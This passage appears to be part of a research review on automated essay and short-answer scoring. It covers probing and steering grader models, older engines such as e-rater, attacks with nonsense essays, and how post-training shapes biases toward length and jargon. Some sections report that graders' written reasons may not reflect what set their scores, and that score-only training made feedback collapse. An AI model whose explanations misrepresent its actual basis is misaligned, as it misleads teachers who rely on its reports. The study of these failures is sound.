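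The information usually faded by the last layer, where $R^2$ was typically about a third lower than at its peak and was below zero in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task. How depth relates to length is less clear. Huang and colleagues found that $R^2$ tended to peak in later layers for short answers than for longer tasks, while Zuo and colleagues found that longer essays relied more on deeper layers. These findings may not conflict, because one team probed whole layers while the other looked at individual neurons, and the short-answer peaks are poorly estimated.

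### Whether length explains the probes' success

Length could account for some of these results. Longer essays tend to get higher marks, and a probe may be able to estimate an essay's length from the activations. If word count correlated at 0.7 with the human scores, it would give an $R^2$ of 0.49 by itself, and a probe that reached 0.77 would add much less than it seemed to.

Huang and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each task, so a probe could have relied on differences in length within its task, though not on the difference between a 47-word answer and a 214-word essay. Their test for chance doesn't rule this out, because it compares each probe with probes trained on randomly shuffled scores, and shuffling destroys any link between score and length as well as the link between score and quality. The partial success of Zuo and colleagues' probes on new questions doesn't rule it out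 either, since a preference for length would also carry over from one question to another. A better test would first predict the scores from word count and then measure how much the activations improve the prediction.

### Steering the score

A probe may find real information about quality that the model does not use when it grades. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can steer the model by changing its activations during grading, then measure how the score changes.

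Huang and colleagues began with 26 highly rated responses. They had Llama 3.3 70B make each one worse on a single criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, while keeping everything else the same and the length within 10%. Two trained raters correctly identified the intended criterion in all 104 altered versions. The researchers then ran both versions through each base model and subtracted the average activations:

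$$d_{\text{grammar}} = \bar{h}_{\text{original}} - \bar{h}_{\text{worse grammar}}$$

The result, scaled to a standard length, is called a direction. It describes how the activations differ when the grammar is better. The two versions were almost equally long, so text length is unlikely to explain the difference.

The researchers compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After a correction for noise, grammar and vocabulary had a similarity of 0.49. The relevance of an essay's argument had a similarity of −0.10 with grammar and 0.08 with cohesion, the use of connecting words to join sentences. So the base models represented an argument's relevance separately from its grammar, which is evidence against the claim that next-token training teaches a model only about surface form. In the short answers, however, grammar and spelling had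 a similarity of 1.00, perhaps because the altered answers mixed the two. For example, one version meant to have worse spelling had also lost its capital letters.

To steer a model, the researchers added a direction to its activations in one layer:

$$h' = h + c\,d$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the change, and the model's expected score was measured before and after it. If the model judges each criterion separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of an essay with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does.

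The choice of direction made almost no difference to the score. The matching direction raised it by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the size of the matching direction's effect. Noise in the directions may hide some of this advantage, since the advantage rose to about 8% among the most reliably measured quarter of directions. It was 1.9% for the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters, so poor grading doesn't seem to explain why the advantage was so small. The directions for five of the six criteria raised scores by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average, but they seem to have done so mostly through something they shared.

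The direction for the sixth criterion, argument relevance, had no detectable effect on the score. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. A direction fitted to the overall human scores raised the models' scores less than the directions for individual criteria did. Huang and colleagues write that this "suggests, but does not show" that the models' scores depend more on surface features than on the information about quality that a probe can find.

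The base models had information about whether an argument was relevant, but steering with it didn't detectably change their scores, while steering with information about spelling did. This is some of the most direct evidence for the last step of Hardy's argument. It also changes the explanation, because the information about content survived training, whereas Hardy suggests that next-token training leads models away from meaning. If the problem is that models don't use this information when grading, a better way of extracting the score might help without any change to pretraining. Sun and colleagues got large gains by adding a scoring head to Llama models, which is consistent with this.

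There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The argument-relevance direction came from only 12 pairs of essays, and adding one direction in one layer may be too crude to imitate a judgement about relevance. The models were poor graders, with a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores, and none was close in size to the leading commercial models. None of the six criteria covered whether a scientific explanation is correct. The models may also have learned the lack of separate control from people, since human raters often let their overall impression of an essay affect their marks for each criterion.

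### Whether written reasons explain a score

Schools can't usually inspect a commercial model's activations, but they can ask it to explain its scores. An explanation is plausible if a reader would accept it as a good reason for the score, but it is faithful only if it describes what actually determined the score. Suppose a grader gives the fluent condensation answer 1 point and explains that the student "describes how moisture collects as the temperature changes". This is plausible because the answer does contain something like that, but the grader may have given the point for the answer's textbook tone.

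A decoder's explanation can affect its score only if the explanation comes first, as it does in Wu and colleagues' grading prompt. Even then, the score can still draw directly on the student's answer, including features left out of the explanation.

A model can give the same scores as a human rater for different reasons. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven models score and comment on 30 emails by American college students learning Chinese. They compared the models' reasons with one human rater's by measuring the cosine similarity of their embeddings. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86, but o1's reasons were the most similar when model and rater gave the same score. For o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reasons were on average no more similar when the scores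 matched (0.60 and 0.57) than when they were a point apart (0.61 and 0.62).

The measurement is crude, though. Before comparing the reasons, Hua and colleagues removed all non-English characters, which would have deleted any Chinese phrases quoted as evidence. They also removed common function words using a standard list that includes "not", so "did not complete the task" and "did complete the task" would have looked the same. Even a perfect measure of similarity would show only whether the model gave the same reasons as the rater, not whether those reasons determined its score.

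Editing the answer is a better test of whether a grader's stated reason affected its score. If a grader cites "in the air as vaper" as its reason for a point, it should no longer give that point once those words are deleted. Wang and colleagues came close to this test when they edited essays by English learners. The language models changed their scores and could also detect the edits when they wrote feedback. That makes the feedback more credible, but the edits could have affected the scores and the feedback separately.

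Human explanations may not be faithful either. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, studied 400 sets of marks and comments by ten tutors on 100 school essays. The tutors marked ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence for their marks. The researchers built a formula to reconstruct each total from these marks and highlights. Removing a criterion changed the reconstructed total substantially, but removing highlighted passages had little effect. The researchers therefore suggest that tutors may choose their evidence after deciding on a mark.

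The formula itself could produce much of this result. It gives every passage highlighted for a criterion the tutor's mark for that criterion, then takes the average. If a tutor highlighted four passages about the characters, deleting three would leave the average unchanged, even if those three were the reason for the mark. To test whether the passages mattered, tutors would have to mark the essay again without them.

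## Surface reliance in human scores and older scoring engines

Most scoring programs learn from human scores. If raters favour long or neat answers, a program trained to match their scores will probably favour them too, whatever its pretraining. This explanation competes with Hardy's, and the history of automated scoring provides evidence for it, because programs were imitating teachers' marks decades before large language models existed.

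### Page's proxes

Ellis Page and colleagues at the University of Connecticut began work on Project Essay Grade, one of the first essay-scoring systems, in December 1964. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguished "trins" from "proxes". A trin is an intrinsic quality that matters to a human judge, such as apt word choice, and a computer usually can't measure it directly. A prox is a measurable stand-in for a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

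In the first experiment, at least four teachers judged the overall quality of each of 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the computer measured 30 proxes in each essay. The table gives some of their correlations with the teachers' judgements:

| Prox | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 |
| Average word length | 0.51 |
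| Number of commas | 0.34 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 |
| Number of spelling errors | −0.21 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 |

A regression on all 30 proxes correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' judgements. On new essays, the program's scores correlated with each teacher's about as well as the teachers' scores correlated with one another. Yet Page wrote that the program "largely ignored order and sequence", so shuffling an essay's sentences would barely have changed its score. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in BERT more than fifty years later.

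Page openly acknowledged that the program simulated human ratings without analysing what an essay meant. The paper sketches a future grader that would break an essay into simple propositions and compare them with those in a model answer. But a later version of the system, which researchers tried on essays from an exam for teachers, still used proxes. Education Week (1995) quoted Page defending them: "the proxes do a good job, and we're getting closer".

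### E-rater and essay length

ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, has used its own engine, e-rater, since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version that calculates a weighted average of ten features, which fall into five groups:

| Quality | What e-rater measured |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | Errors and stylistic faults per word |
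| Organisation | How many parts of a standard five-paragraph essay were present |
| Development | Average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words were, and how long |
| Content | How closely the words matched those in essays at each score level |

Organisation and development generally had the most weight. Content features accounted for only 15% of the weight on average, and they depended on the words a student used rather than what the student claimed.

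Attali and Burstein acknowledge that a program that scores essays only by length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but that such a program is clearly not valid. In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found that the first e-rater explained little of the variation in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length already predicted. A 2001 version did better and depended less on length because it relied more on topical content and vocabulary. The 2006 version divided error counts by the number of words to reduce the influence of length, but its measure of development was still a kind of length.

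ETS also learned little from agreement with human scores about how much each feature should count. Attali and Burstein fitted the weights to each essay question, fitted them to a whole testing programme, and used one fixed set for every programme. Agreement was much the same with all three methods.

None of these engines learned to predict the next token, although e-rater used some simple statistics about word order. Its grammar check looked for pairs of neighbouring words that were rarer than expected in edited text, and a 2016 version added a measure based on counts of short word sequences. So e-rater slightly favoured probable text, but that can't explain why its scores depended on length.

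### Attempts to fool e-rater

ETS tested e-rater's weaknesses itself. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. According to NCTE, an American association of English teachers, e-rater came within one point of human readers 65% of the time, while the readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time. E-rater scored essays too high more often than too low. Some of the essays that it gave the top score of 6, but that readers scored very low, repeated whole paragraphs or used key phrases from the question.

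The specialists were trying to cause errors, so the 65% doesn't measure e-rater's accuracy on ordinary essays. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail if a high-stakes test used it alone. In a later summary under the same title, Powers and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters.

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a more extreme test. In 2014, Perelman and three students built a program that turned up to three keywords into a long, meaningless essay. They based the program largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published. One generated sentence reads, "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession."

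In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman describes submitting the essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. Of 38 essays, 16 got the top score of 6, and none got less than 4. Another essay got 0, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately. All but two of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, and Perelman takes this as evidence that e-rater rewards length. The evidence would be stronger with the lengths of the other 22 essays for comparison.

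Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) responded on behalf of ETS in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They used Perelman's program to generate 106,239 essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them 4 or 5. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores, but still much higher than the essays deserved. However, a separate classifier that used e-rater's features told the generated essays from real ones without error. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real tests, and human raters had already given nearly all of those the lowest score or marked them unscorable. They add that in tests such as the GRE, a large difference between e-rater's score and a human rater's typically sends the essay to another person.

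Perelman replied that the classifier solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could run the program during an exam. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. Cahill and colleagues agree that a student is unlikely to produce pure nonsense, and acknowledge that a mixture of nonsense and reasonable text may be harder to detect. They also cite an ETS experiment in which software replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

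Some evidence also comes from real students. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. One explanation they suggested was that coaching schools teach students to memorise long passages, which human raters may recognise as off topic.

Perelman's nonsense essays also show that a grader can depend on surface form without preferring probable text. The essays combine rare words that seldom occur together, so a language model should assign them very low probability. E-rater's word-sequence measure separated them from real essays almost completely. A grader with a strong likelihood bias would tend to mark such essays down, but e-rater gave them high scores.

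Short-answer programs had similar weaknesses. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tested three of the best open-source programs from the competition that produced ASAP-SAS by making answers longer, repeating words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary. Some of these tricks had considerable effects, but some programs were much more vulnerable than others.

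### What human raters respond to

Handwriting, spelling and length can affect the marks human raters give for other qualities, and tired raters may apply a rubric less consistently. In a halo effect, a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others.

A scoring program can copy some of these biases more easily than others. If it receives only typed text, it can learn that raters mark down misspellings, but a rater's dislike of messy handwriting mostly adds noise to the scores it learns from, because the handwriting isn't in its input. ETS has pointed out that researchers know little about what goes on in a rater's mind, and that this could undermine confidence in programs that emulate human ratings.

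A halo effect could explain one pattern in Page's results. In 1966, eight teachers rated each of 256 essays for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, and Page used the same 30 proxes to predict each rating. After statistical corrections, the correlation was 0.78 for both ideas and creativity but only 0.69 for mechanics. It is odd that proxes such as comma counts and word length should predict ideas better than mechanics. Teachers impressed by a student's vocabulary may have rated the ideas more highly as a result. But students with good ideas may also know more words, and the teachers did distinguish between the five qualities to some extent.

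Length is the easiest of these influences to measure. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compares how strongly it correlated with human scores and with scores from Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers prompted without any scored examples:

| Essays | Human scores | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (American students in grades 6–10) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (some by university students learning English, most from older datasets) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
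| ELLIPSE (English learners) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The researchers interpret the first row as a sign that the model kept to the rubric while people confused length with quality, but random error in the model's scores is a simpler explanation. The published figures imply that the model's scores on ASAP 2.0 correlated at about 0.6 with the human scores. If the model's scores were just the human scores plus random errors, their correlation with length would be about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43, close to the 0.47 in the table. A grader that makes more random errors will look less sensitive to length, even if it judges essays in the same way.

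Random errors can't explain the ELLIPSE result, because they would have pushed the model's correlation below the human figure of 0.18, and it was 0.33. They can't explain the DREsS result either, because the model's correlation there wasn't below the human figure. So the model responded more strongly than the human raters to length, or to something that goes with length, such as a wider vocabulary. It can't have learned this from the human scores, because the researchers didn't train it on them.

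### When length is evidence

A correlation between scores and length is not always a fault. Cahill and colleagues point out that students who write well often write more in a timed exam. A longer essay also has room for more reasons and examples, so length is a reasonable sign of how well a student develops an argument, if the construct includes that skill.

Length is only a sign of development, and it can mislead in both directions. Perelman recounts that Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, ran Abraham Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early engines, and it got 2s and 3s. Padding is the opposite case because it adds words without development. Walsh and Ivan tested their system for this by repeating whole answers, and the average score fell, as it should.

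Length is weaker evidence of understanding in a short answer. A student needs enough words to state both ideas in the condensation question, so a three-word answer is unlikely to deserve a score of 2. Once both ideas are there, further words add no evidence. The misspelled answer gets full marks with 20 words, five fewer than the fluent answer, which gets no marks.

### How a fine-tuned grader can learn length

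Suppose a developer fine-tunes a grader on twenty answers to the condensation question. At first, the grader gives every answer 1, so its QWK is 0. The table sorts the answers by length and by the teacher's score:

| | Under 10 words | 10 to 24 words | 25 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher gives 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Teacher gives 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The grader could learn to give 0 to the short answers, 1 to the medium-length ones and 2 to the long ones. It would match the teacher on 12 answers and be one point off on the other 8. Observed agreement would be 0.90 and chance agreement 0.75, so QWK would rise from 0 to 0.60 even though the grader used no science. If the misspelled and fluent answers came from another class, the grader would score the misspelled answer 1 instead of 2 and the fluent answer 2 instead of 0.

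A language model can also learn from the content of the answers, but fine-tuning reinforces anything that brings its scores closer to the teacher's. As long as length and understanding are correlated in the training answers, fine-tuning does little to teach the model to separate them.

In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) tried something similar with real essays. They trained a simple neural network on the ASAP essays, where length had an average correlation of 0.70 with the human scores. The network normally averaged its output over all the words in an essay, which hides the essay's length. When they changed the calculation so that longer essays produced larger totals, average QWK rose from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as the best neural networks of the time. The change didn't help on TOEFL essays, where length correlated less with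 score (0.59).

This fits the idea that information about essay length helped the network, but about 70% of the improvement came from one of the eight ASAP questions, where length was only weakly related to the scores. The change also made almost no difference to XLNet, a pretrained model, which had a QWK of 0.766 without it. XLNet may already have been using length, or it may have been relying on better signs of quality.

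Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, criticise the field for concentrating on models that beat earlier ones on a standard dataset. If the human scores in that dataset depend partly on essay length, a model that is changed to ignore length may fall in the rankings even though it has become a better measure of writing.

### What remains for next-token training to explain

Page's program and e-rater relied on surface features, though neither was trained to predict the next token. Finding the same reliance in a fine-tuned language model is therefore weak evidence for Hardy's theory, because the model could have learned it from the human scores.

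Human bias may have contributed to the decoder penalty in Hardy's meta-analysis, which mostly compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted decoders. Some of the encoders' lead could come from copying the raters' biases, including any preference for longer answers, rather than from understanding the answers better. Comparing the models on answers of equal length would help show how much.

Prompted graders are harder to explain this way. In the experiment with informal essays, Llama 3.3 70B took off 1.9 points for informal language, although nobody had trained it on scores for those essays. Llama 3.1 70B also seemed unusually strict about language on ELLIPSE. With a short prompt, it scored grammar about one point lower than human raters did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. The raters may have made allowances for English learners, whom the prompt didn't mention. Barkaoui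 and Woodworth cite research in which e-rater was less severe than human raters on language errors, so this strictness isn't typical of all automated scoring.

Pretraining could have made these models strict about language, though perhaps because the training text contains human judgements, such as marked essays and complaints about bad grammar, rather than because of the next-token objective. Both Llama models had also been through post-training, which commonly uses people's preferences between responses, so they could have picked up a human taste for polished writing without any essay scores.

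## What training after pretraining changes

The Llama models that marked down informal and learner English had been trained to do more than predict the next token of web text, as has almost every model a school might now use for grading. Post-training could correct a preference for surface form if it rewards judging content, but it could also strengthen that preference or create a new one if it rewards something else.

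If a model grades the same answers better after post-training than before, it might only have learned to apply a rubric, since a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions. It is easier to look at what each training stage rewards and how the resulting models grade than to interpret that comparison.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good responses, still uses next-token prediction. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, train essay graders in the same way and write the loss as

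$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

where $X$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the target response. Unlike the pretraining loss, this one counts only the response.

Suppose a training example contains the condensation question, its rubric and the misspelled answer, with "2" as the target response. The words "vaper" and "likwid" are part of $X$ and the loss comes only from the score, so the model gains nothing by learning to predict those words. If the model raises the probability of "2" from 0.2 to 0.8, its loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22. Next-token prediction can therefore reward judging an answer when the token to be predicted is the score.

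General instruction tuning covers many tasks besides grading, such as writing summaries, explanations and code. It helps a model recognize evidence of understanding only on tasks where a good response depends on finding that evidence.

### Learning from preferences

In preference learning, people compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a number, and then train the chatbot to write responses that get high numbers. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response $R_1$ to $R_2$, given request $Q$, is

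$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(r(Q, R_1) - r(Q, R_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's number and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The formula takes no account of why people chose a response. If they tend to choose correct responses, correctness earns reward, and if they tend to choose long ones, so does length.

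In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the response pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

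The jargon test resembles the problem of the fluent condensation answer. One plain response said that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, and the rewritten version used phrases such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". A grader that favors this kind of writing might well give a point to the condensation answer's "moisture gradually passes through the surface".

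When only one of two responses in the training data contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned small imbalances like this one into stronger preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but 0.36 with the reward models' choices.

Further training could undo part of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues added preference pairs in which the rejected response had the exaggerated feature, and the reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. So preference data can change these biases, but the experiment doesn't prove that preference data created them, because each reward model started as a pretrained Gemma or Llama model and the researchers did not compare them with base models. They also did not test a confident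 tone, which could have a similar effect if people tend to choose responses that sound sure.

More preference data may also help. *WorldPM* (2025) found that reward models relied less on style as they got larger and were trained on more data, though they still relied on it more than people did. Accuracy held steady on pairs where people had chosen the longer response and kept improving where they had chosen the shorter one. The models apparently learned early that people usually prefer longer responses, and learned the exceptions more slowly.

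Finished chatbots differ in these preferences too. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of responses with the same content, which an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another, one used headings, lists and similar formatting while the other was plain prose. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer or formatted response, minus the share in which it chose the other:

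| Model | Longer | Formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

All five models were first trained on next-token prediction, so that objective can't by itself explain why Llama favored padded responses and Claude did not. The companies used different pretraining text and different post-training, and either could explain the difference. The length test had only 50 pairs, so Claude's slight preference for short responses could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is large.

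Most models favored formatting more than human judges did. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human judges chose the formatted response 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Twelve-year-olds rarely use headings in short science answers, but the result matters for typed essays and reports.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which a response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training compares each response's reward with the average for the group:

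$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If one of four responses is correct, its $A$ is 1.73 and each wrong response has an $A$ of −0.58. Training then makes responses like the correct one more likely and the others less likely.

When the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, polished writing doesn't raise it. This reward is therefore closer than human preferences are to what a science marker cares about. But a response that reaches the right answer through bad logic gets the same reward as one with a sound argument. The model is also solving the problem itself, whereas a grader has to follow someone else's attempt, including mistakes the model would never make.

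This kind of training has made models much better at reasoning. Models that began with next-token pretraining have since proved open mathematical conjectures, so such pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning to reason. Hardy's worry still applies in a narrower form, because a model may be able to reason but not do so when it grades. Some effects of pretraining can also remain after reinforcement learning. For example, o1 still decoded probable messages more accurately than improbable ones.

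### Reasoning effort and scoring accuracy

If graders make mistakes because they judge too quickly, letting them reason for longer should help. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested this on 900 conversations from Khan Academy, the education nonprofit where Frohn works. In each conversation, an AI assistant asked a high-school student to explain an answer to a math question. The students' explanations averaged only about 15 to 22 words per conversation. Three trained people judged each explanation against two or three criteria, and the majority decision counted as correct.

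The table shows Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that is identical to QWK when there are only two possible scores:

| Reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | not available | 0.713 | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| Low | 0.794 | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| Medium | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
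| High | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 |

GPT-5.4 improved from 0.701 to 0.760 with low reasoning effort and then levelled off. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed near 0.79 at every effort level, while the two smaller GPT models got worse at low effort before recovering. Across all the models, the upward trend was statistically significant, but no increase from one effort level to the next was significant on its own.

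Even the "no reasoning" setting included some reasoning, because the prompt always asked for a reason of up to 25 words before the decision. GPT-5.4's low setting added only about 42 tokens on average. The study therefore compared a little reasoning with somewhat more, which may be why the differences are small. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered more for the smallest model. When Frohn raised it from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 Nano's kappa rose from 0.564 to 0.750.

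Repeating the grading didn't help much either. Taking the majority of seven decisions by the same model raised kappa by at most 0.02, because the models usually made the same decision each time, even when it was wrong. A model that interprets a criterion too loosely or too strictly may apply the same interpretation again when given more time, much as the models in Hardy's example kept accepting "frustrated" as one of Rose's traits.

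Results on mathematical proofs are similarly mixed. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on which proofs should pass stayed at 84% when its reasoning increased from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 72% to 84% between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. For essays, reasoning may even make scoring less accurate. Frohn cites an experiment by Yoshida in which the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini scored English learners' essays less accurately than GPT-4o mini, partly because they were too generous.

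### Fine-tuning on scored answers

A developer can also train a model on the grading task itself by fine-tuning it on human scores. This rewards evidence of understanding only to the extent that the human scores reflect it.

Yang and colleagues followed one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, through several kinds of training on essays by Chinese primary-school children. The table gives its QWK for the overall score and the average for 20 separate qualities, such as depth of thought and the quality of the ending:

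| Training | Overall | Separate qualities |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted only | 0.235 | 0.154 |
| Fine-tuned to give scores | 0.432 | 0.193 |
| Fine-tuned to write feedback, then scores | 0.528 | 0.387 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.579 | 0.420 |
| The same, with an estimate from BERT in the prompt | 0.656 | 0.439 |

Training on scores alone greatly improved the model's overall scoring but did little to improve its scoring of separate qualities. The model may have learned what good essays look like in general without learning to tell good structure from good content. Training it to write feedback on each quality before scoring helped much more. Gemini 3 had written the example feedback after seeing the human scores, so the model was also learning from a stronger model's explanation of those scores.

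Including feedback in the target brings back the problem of equal weighting, though. If the target contains 300 tokens of feedback and one for the score, raising the probability of the correct score from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the total loss by 1.39. The model could get the same reduction by lowering its loss on every feedback token by less than 0.005. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the reward can depend directly on the score. In this case, most of the reward came from agreement with the human scores and the rest from similarity to Gemini's feedback.

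A number in the prompt can easily influence a grader. Replacing BERT's estimate with the same number for every essay lowered the model's overall QWK to 0.411, well below the 0.579 it reached with no estimate. The model apparently relied on the number at the expense of the essay.

These figures come from a single training run and a test set of about 95 essays. The researchers included only essays that received the same overall score from two experts. On the full set of essays, the two experts' scores agreed with a QWK of only 0.57, so the model would probably do worse on ordinary essays.

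Fine-tuning doesn't always beat prompting. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood compared the two in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), using 1,001 transcribed interview answers from applicants to healthcare courses, scored for qualities such as empathy. Their best fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average QWK of 0.32. A much larger model reached 0.62 with separate prompts for each criterion, each containing three scored examples. The difference in size makes this an unfair test of the two methods. The small model also had little to learn from in the human scores, because 85% of them were 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale. Huynh and colleagues mainly blame the rubric, which described broad qualities and stayed the same for every scenario.

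They had first tried a BERT-like encoder that turns sentences into embeddings. It grouped "moving toward the friend" with "walking away from the friend", presumably because both are about distance, but these are opposite answers to a question about comforting a grieving friend. So an encoder can also capture an answer's topic and miss the part that determines its score.

### Rewarding feedback as well as scores

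Reinforcement learning can reward a grader for its reasons too. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write feedback on an essay and then score it, using the ASAP essays. The total reward is

$$r = -\frac{|s - \hat{s}|}{0.1\,M} + r_{\text{feedback}}$$

where $s$ is the human score, $\hat{s}$ is the model's score and $M$ is the range of the scale. The feedback reward is the share of yes-or-no rubric items that the feedback satisfies, according to another language model. There are 166 items across the eight essay questions, and they cover such matters as whether the feedback supports its claims with evidence from the essay. On a scale from 0 to 3, being one point off costs 3.3, while the feedback reward can never exceed 1.

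The trained model's average QWK was 0.803, compared with 0.784 for a version fine-tuned only to output scores. Reinforcement learning on scores alone reached 0.802, so the rubric accounted for almost none of the improvement.

The models differed in their feedback, which satisfied an average of 62% of the rubric items for the untrained model, 68% after training with both rewards, and 45% after training on scores alone. Two engineers compared feedback on 240 essays, each judging part of the set. In 89% of cases, they preferred the untrained model's feedback to that of the model trained only on scores.

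Jin and colleagues tracked QWK and feedback quality during score-only training on one essay question. QWK rose from 0.05 to above 0.83, while feedback quality improved briefly and then collapsed. Their explanation is that the model at first used the feedback to work out the score, then learned to predict the score directly from the essay, so nothing kept the feedback good. If they are right, rewarding agreement can teach a model to skip explaining the evidence, and this can't be detected from its QWK.

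The rubric reward doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the evidence either. It is based on the feedback, so the model could write well-supported comments while basing its score on something else, such as length. The reward for *VEHME* (2025), a mathematics grader, comes somewhat closer to guaranteeing this because it depends partly on locating the student's error. A grader that gives the right mark but places the error in the wrong line would lose some reward.

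A rubric also can't cover qualities that nobody has managed to write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models that learned directly from people's choices with models restricted to written criteria and programmed checks. They estimate that at least 85% of the predictable preference in mathematics and code can be put into words, but only 61–85% in creative writing and peer review. This limit should matter less for the condensation question, because its rubric lists the two ideas that earn points.

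### How recent models grade

Some recent models agree closely with human scores without any fine-tuning. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, tested four models on answers from Massachusetts's state exams, with the official rubric and sample answers in the prompt. English answers received separate scores for reading comprehension and for written expression. The table gives QWK:

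| Model | Maths | Science | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.785 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.874 | not calculated | 0.564 | 0.393 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.755 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.778 |

All four models agreed with people least on writing, where grammar and style count. A grader that attended mainly to surface form might be expected to do best there. But low agreement could also mean that a model was much stricter about errors than the human raters, and the published figures don't show the direction of the disagreements.

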